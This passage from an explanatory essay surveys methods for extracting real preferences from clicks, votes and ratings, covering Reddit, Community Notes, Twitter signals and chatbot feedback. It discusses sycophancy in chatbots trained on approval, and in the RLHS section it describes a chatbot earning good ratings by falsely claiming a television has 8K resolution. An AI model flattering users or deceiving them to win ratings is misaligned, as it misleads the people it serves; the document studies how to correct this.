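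Human approval may also have influenced these models indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data was written by more capable AI models that had gone through preference training. If approval made those models sycophantic, an open model could have learned sycophancy by imitating them, which would look like an effect of supervised fine-tuning. In a preliminary check, the researchers found that the Stanford dataset of Reddit comments activated the sycophancy pattern less than either the fine-tuning or the preference data. This suggests that Reddit comments are less sycophantic than chatbot replies, but it doesn't show whether Reddit users upvote more agreeable comments.

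These papers address how much each training stage contributes to a finished model's sycophancy, whereas OpenAI needed to know why the GPT-4o update was more sycophantic than the version before it. OpenAI describes such updates as new rounds of post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Any sycophancy from pre-training would presumably have been in both versions, so it can't easily explain the change. A thumbs reward could therefore account for little of the sycophancy in a typical assistant and still make one update much more sycophantic. To measure its effect, a developer would have to train two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one with the thumbs reward and one without, and keep everything else the same.

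## Methods for recovering preferences from ambiguous clicks

Correcting one fault in one-click feedback usually leaves the others in place. For example, giving more weight to the opinions of people who rarely vote doesn't show whether they voted out of loyalty. Anyone repairing a score therefore has to decide first what is wrong with it, and each repair depends on an assumption that the clicks alone can't confirm.

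### Separate buttons for separate judgements

People in Lu's survey upvoted the same advice for different reasons. Some agreed with it, some found it valuable and some simply liked it. A site can separate these meanings by providing more than one button. LessWrong, a discussion forum mainly about rationality and AI, lets readers cast two votes on each comment. One is for overall value and affects the comment's position and its author's reputation score. The other is for agreement and affects neither. A reader who thinks a comment is wrong but well argued can therefore upvote it and mark disagreement.

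A separate agreement button adds little if people who disagree with a comment also downvote its overall value. Some overlap is reasonable because a false claim makes a comment less valuable, so a correlation between the two scores wouldn't show that voters were confusing them. A better test would be to show the same comments to two groups, one with both buttons and one with a single button, and check whether people who disagree downvote less when they can express disagreement separately.

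Reddit's moderators can hide the downvote arrow in their own forums. Some did so because members were using it to punish different opinions or tastes, or because a few readers downvoted every new post before others could see it. Communities for creative work also worried that downvotes discouraged beginners. Opponents replied that members would lose a way to mark spam and false posts.

Of eight Reddit communities that announced they would hide the downvote arrow, four were still hiding it in February 2017 and four had restored it, one after only ten hours. Some had meant the change to be temporary. Others found that people could still downvote with a keyboard shortcut or from a phone. The remaining downvotes then came only from people who used those methods, which introduced a new flaw into the voting data.

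Some communities preferred to keep the downvote arrow and display a rule about its use, such as downvoting irrelevant posts but not opinions. Reddit's general guidelines already contain a similar rule, which users often ignore, though a reminder beside the button might work better. Members disagreed about whether hiding downvotes would improve posts, and their discussions don't settle the question.

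### Weighting votes by how often people vote

Inverse propensity weighting addresses unequal participation. It divides each vote by the chance that a person with that opinion would vote, so that each voter also stands in for similar people who stayed silent. In the earlier example, 100 people read an article and 60 were satisfied, but it received 3 upvotes and 4 downvotes because satisfied readers voted 5% of the time and dissatisfied readers 10% of the time. The weighted counts are

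upvotes: 3 / 0.05 = 60

downvotes: 4 / 0.10 = 40

This recovers the true approval rate of 60%. The result is sensitive to chance, because each upvote now represents 20 readers. One more upvote would raise the weighted count to 80 and the approval rate to 67%.

The correction is hard to apply because sites rarely know the voting rates. If the site wrongly assumed that 5% of dissatisfied readers also voted, the weighted counts would be 60 and 80, and approval would be 43%, the same as with no correction. If it assumed 20%, approval would be 75%. The site can't tell from the votes which assumption is right. It would also expect three upvotes and four downvotes if only 30 readers were satisfied and 10% of them voted, while 5.7% of the other 70 voted. To choose between these explanations, the site needs outside evidence, such as the opinions of a random sample of readers. The LaunchCast researchers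 collected similar evidence by having users rate randomly chosen songs.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to estimate the missing rates for chatbots. Their example is a user copying a reply. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they like it. The method therefore estimates two probabilities for each reply: p, that the user likes it, and t, that the user would act on a reply of that kind. If the user did not copy the reply, the chance that they liked it anyway is

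p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose p is 0.6. If a user doesn't copy a factual answer with t = 0.8, there is a 23% chance that they liked it. For casual conversation with t = 0.1, the chance is 57%. The reward model then treats the uncopied reply as liked and disliked in those proportions, instead of counting it as a failure.

The table shows how much of the variation in known ratings three reward models could explain, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

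| Dataset | No correction | Plain inverse weighting | Estimating both probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer and hardly better on the other two datasets. Wang and colleagues say this is because the method still counts every reply without a reaction as disliked.

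Their own method did much better, but this was on simulated feedback. They took datasets that already contained ratings and randomly chose which favourable ratings the reward model could see. Even in the simulations with the lowest reaction rate, users reacted to 10% of the replies they liked, whereas hearts on Meta's chatbot are far rarer.

The two probabilities would also be hard to separate in real logs, which record only how often people copy, and that depends on p × t. A copying rate of 6% fits p = 0.6 and t = 0.1 as well as it fits p = 0.1 and t = 0.6. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of who liked what are correct, but those estimates can't be confirmed from logs. They also assume that everyone who copies a reply likes it. A user who sends a heart to say goodbye breaks that assumption, so the method could correct for silence and still wrongly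 treat hearts as evidence of liking.

### Discounting support from one side

X's Community Notes has to deal with raters who tend to mark down notes by political opponents. The programme does this with a formula that Twitter employees introduced when it was called Birdwatch (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*):

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The general mean μ reflects how favourable ratings are overall, and the rater term iᵤ reflects how lenient the rater is. The rater's viewpoint fᵤ and the note's viewpoint fₙ can each be positive or negative, so their product is positive when their signs match and negative when they differ. The note term iₙ measures how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain. X uses this term as the note's score, and the original version displayed a note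 if its score reached 0.40. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives the same threshold.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and raters have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Three notes each receive ten ratings:

| Note | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Total helpful | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | 0.20 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.50 |
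| C | 10 of 10 | (nobody rated it) | 100% | 0.12 |

For note A, the formula has to predict 1 for one side and 0 for the other:

0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1

0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0

The solution is iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5, so viewpoint explains most of the note's support and X does not display it. Both sides approve of note B at the same rate, so its viewpoint is 0 and its note term is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is above the threshold. An earlier version of Birdwatch required 84% of ratings to be helpful, a rule that would have displayed notes A and C and rejected B.

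Note C is harder because the ratings alone don't determine its score. They require iₙ + fₙ to equal 0.7, which could mean that the note is excellent or that its own side is loyal. The formula resolves this with penalties on large values: 0.15 times the square of the note term, but only 0.03 times the square of the viewpoint. The cheapest combination makes the viewpoint five times as large as the note term, which gives a note term of about 0.12. A note therefore can't earn a high score until people from both sides have rated it. (These calculations ignore the slight effect of the penalties on notes A and B.)

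The software infers raters' viewpoints from which notes they rate alike, without being told which party they support, and places everyone on a single line. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still uses one dimension to avoid finding false patterns in too little data. If raters divide over something unrelated to that line, a note's supporters may come from both ends of it, and the formula will wrongly treat their agreement as a broad consensus.

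The original version also removed roughly half of raters and ratings before the final calculation. It kept only raters whose early ratings matched the notes' provisional verdicts at least 66% of the time. This excluded careless and malicious raters, but could also exclude people who were right when most others were wrong.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the formula with surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes selected by the formula were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. People who saw notes selected by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree. Republicans rated the formula's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than those from simpler methods, and Democrats about three points.

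Twitter used that survey to help choose among several formulas, so the winner's result may have been partly luck. In a new survey in April 2022, notes with high scores reduced agreement by about 26%. The second survey used a lower minimum score, so weaker notes may explain some of the drop from the first survey's result. Either result supports the formula, although a rule that rewards agreement across viewpoints can't detect a mistake that both sides share.

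### Unresolved and slow notes

The formula is so strict that most notes are never published. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes Tow Center speaks to contributors* reports that X never displays the vast majority of the almost two million notes available to download. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison of the programme across languages, found that an average of 10.9% of notes were classed as helpful in languages with more than 1,000 notes, but only 5.83% in Polish. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), 87.9% of about 30,000 health notes never left the category "Needs More Ratings".

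Notes rated helpful often arrive after many people have already seen the post. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the median time from writing a note to its being rated helpful was 6.2 hours, and the median time from a post to its first helpful note was 15.3 hours.

Columbia Journalism Review attributes the backlog to raters who never reach a consensus. A shortage of ratings probably contributes too. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been broadly declining since May 2024. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of notes rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that the total number of ratings hardly changed (1.59 × 0.65 = 1.03).

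Wojcik and colleagues accepted that some good notes would not be shown, because they cared more about keeping poor notes off the site. An accurate note on a divisive subject may stay hidden because one side rejects it, so the absence of a note is little evidence that a post is accurate.

### Calibrating clicks against a trusted signal

A platform may have dozens of signals but no clear idea how strongly each one indicates value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) propose choosing an "anchor", a signal whose meaning is fairly certain, and using it to work out what the others mean. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button on notifications about tweets, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

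As a simplified example, suppose 2% of people who don't value a notification press "See less often", and nobody else does. If 0.7% of the people who clicked on notifications also pressed it, 0.7 / 2 = 35% of them did not value what they saw, and 65% did. If only 0.1% of the people who replied pressed it, 95% of them valued the tweet. A reply is therefore better evidence of value than a click, and nobody had to choose the weights by hand.

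The real model used three days of Twitter data and gave similar figures. It started from a 50% chance that a user valued a notification and raised this to 65% after a click, 77% after the user watched a video, 93% after a reply and 95% if the user stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds.

The example assumes that clicking does not itself make people more likely to press the button, but in practice it did, probably because people open a tweet to find out whether they want it. When the researchers left this effect out, a click lowered their model's estimate of the chance that a user valued the tweet from 50% to 32%. They found this implausible and added the effect to the model. The change was sensible, but because they made it in response to an implausible result, the plausibility of the final figures is weak evidence that they are right.

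The model also needed an estimate of how people behave when they value a notification and when they don't. The researchers estimated this by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with notifications that its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They did not check the results against a survey, although they recommend doing so.

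In this model, "value" means roughly the opposite of whatever makes people press "See less often". Someone who enjoys angry arguments may never press it, so an angry reply would count as strong evidence of value. The choice of anchor therefore matters, and Milli and colleagues decided against Twitter's favourite button, the predecessor of its like, because people also pressed it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

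### Choosing weights

Even when a platform knows how well each action reflects value, giving the most weight to the best indicator can be a mistake. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, analyse a platform that ranks two items by a weighted sum of predicted actions, as X does. They consider three properties of each action:

- **Value-faithfulness** is how much more often users take the action on an item they would value more on reflection than on one they would value less.
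- **Variance** is how noisy the platform's predictions of the action are. Rare actions tend to be noisier because the platform has fewer examples to learn from.
- **Strategy-robustness** is how costly it is for whoever made the item to provoke the action artificially, for example with a misleading headline.

For users, the best weights follow a simple rule:

weight ∝ value-faithfulness / variance

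Suppose a like has a value-faithfulness of 0.5 and a variance of 1, while a rarer reaction has a value-faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 4. Dividing value-faithfulness by variance gives weights of 0.5 and 0.25, so the like should count twice as much even though it reflects value half as well. With these weights, the platform ranks the better item first about 69% of the time. If it ignored variance and gave the rarer reaction twice the weight of the like, that would fall to about 67%.

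Manipulation does not appear in the rule because, in the model, two producers face the same costs and put the same effort into provoking clicks, so their efforts cancel out. Users see the same ranking they would have seen without manipulation, but both producers have wasted their effort and would be better off if the platform favoured actions that are hard to provoke. This result fails if one producer is more willing to mislead people, because the efforts no longer cancel out. It also fails if manipulation makes the content itself worse, because users are then worse off whichever item ranks first. The paper quotes leaked Facebook documents reporting that European political parties felt the platform's 2018 change to its weights had pushed them towards negative messages.

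Milli and colleagues also applied the rule to data on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They compared the rule's weights with Facebook's, which had counted every emoji reaction five times as much as a like, and with weights based on value-faithfulness alone. The rule's weights produced rankings with more value to users, less misinformation and more reputable sources than either alternative.

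The result for user value is partly circular, because the researchers defined value by "Love" reactions and by how closely other reactions correlated with them. They describe this definition as an illustration and suggest that a platform could use surveys instead. The results for misinformation and source quality are more persuasive, since neither was part of the definition. But the researchers reordered links from old data without showing the new rankings to anyone, so they could not observe how users or publishers would have responded.

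### Asking people what they want

If people click on impulse, better weights won't necessarily reveal what they would choose after thinking. A platform can ask them, but they may not know what to say. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an interview helps. They asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and the qualities they wanted in posts. The other half wrote a second description using written prompts that covered much the same points. An AI model built a feed of Bluesky posts from each description, and participants compared their two unlabeled feeds.

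| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| With written prompts | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Participants significantly preferred the interview feeds, while the written prompts did no better than the original description. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in their first feeds. Sometimes one question was enough to improve a feed. One person who had asked for sports news told the interviewer which leagues they followed, and their feed was no longer full of soccer.

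An earlier version of the interview produced no overall preference, with 40% of participants preferring the interview feed and 38% their original one. Participants in that version were more likely to feel strongly in either direction. The interview often added details that diluted what mattered most. One person who had mainly asked for positive posts ended up with a description focused on fashion, and preferred the original feed. The researchers then made changes that included asking people how important each answer was. Asking this may partly explain the later version's success, but the two versions were separate studies, so comparing them doesn't show which change helped.

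Both feeds in the experiment came from what people said they wanted, so the study shows that an interview can improve a stated preference, but not that the resulting feed is better than one based on clicks. Some participants may have recognised the interview feed and favoured it because they had worked harder on it. Participants also rated their feeds immediately, in a single session, and their detailed wishes may not last.

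### Ratings after the outcome is known

Time to think doesn't help someone who lacks the relevant facts. A shopper can't tell whether a chatbot's advice was good until they know whether the product does what they need. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained chatbots on ratings that took the outcome into account.

The researchers argue that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence. For example, it can earn a good rating by falsely saying that a television has 8K resolution. The chatbot gains nothing from the false claim if the rater learns what the television can do before giving the rating. Waiting for real purchases would be slow and would expose people to bad advice, so the researchers had an AI model simulate the user's decision, its outcome and the rating. They argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect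 as long as the chatbot's claims don't affect it.

They then tested two chatbots on 200 people, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Participants chose among products to meet a stated requirement, rated the chatbot, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Usefulness scores ranged from −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, with 0 for buying nothing.

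| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Usefulness of the decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots nearly the same immediate ratings, although one led people to decisions that were worse on average than buying nothing. A company that relied on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings at the end of a conversation would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

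Participants learned the outcome minutes later in the same session, so the experiment did not test a real delay. Over a week, some users would forget the conversation, ignore the request for a rating or be unable to tell whether the advice had caused the result. Those who did respond might be the ones with complaints, which would reintroduce selection bias. Cursor's measure of whether edits remain in a program is closer to a real delayed signal, and it doesn't require anyone to answer a question. Collecting ratings after the outcome is also better suited to a purchase with a definite requirement than to emotional support, where people may disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

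### What developers have tried on language models

Researchers have used the methods for missing feedback and delayed ratings to train language models, but they simulated the users in both cases. Wang and colleagues used their corrected reward model to train two small chatbots, which did better on three safety tests than chatbots trained on uncorrected feedback. Liang and colleagues went further and tested their finished chatbots on people.

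Meta's experiment with hearts, which involved real users, is the nearest equivalent to separate buttons. Han and colleagues scored helpfulness and safety separately, so hearts did not have to stand for everything, but users still had only a heart to express several meanings.

The anchor method, the weighting rule and the interviews were tests on notifications, shared links and feeds, whereas X uses the Community Notes formula daily. Researchers have begun to apply the formula to AI-written text. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses the formula's note term to measure how helpful raters find AI-written notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using it as a reward in training, but presents this as a research agenda, not a result.

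The formula would be difficult to apply to ordinary chatbot conversations because it needs ratings of the same text from several people with different viewpoints, and usually only one person sees a chatbot's reply. The proposed solution is to train a reward model to predict how various types of user would rate a reply, then calculate the note term from those predictions. The score would then depend on how accurately the model predicts the ratings of people who never saw the reply.

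An anchor would be easier to add, since chatbots already collect negative reactions. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong, so it could take the place of "See less often". But people who enjoy undeserved flattery have no reason to press thumbs-down, and a reward model calibrated this way would still count the flattery as valuable.
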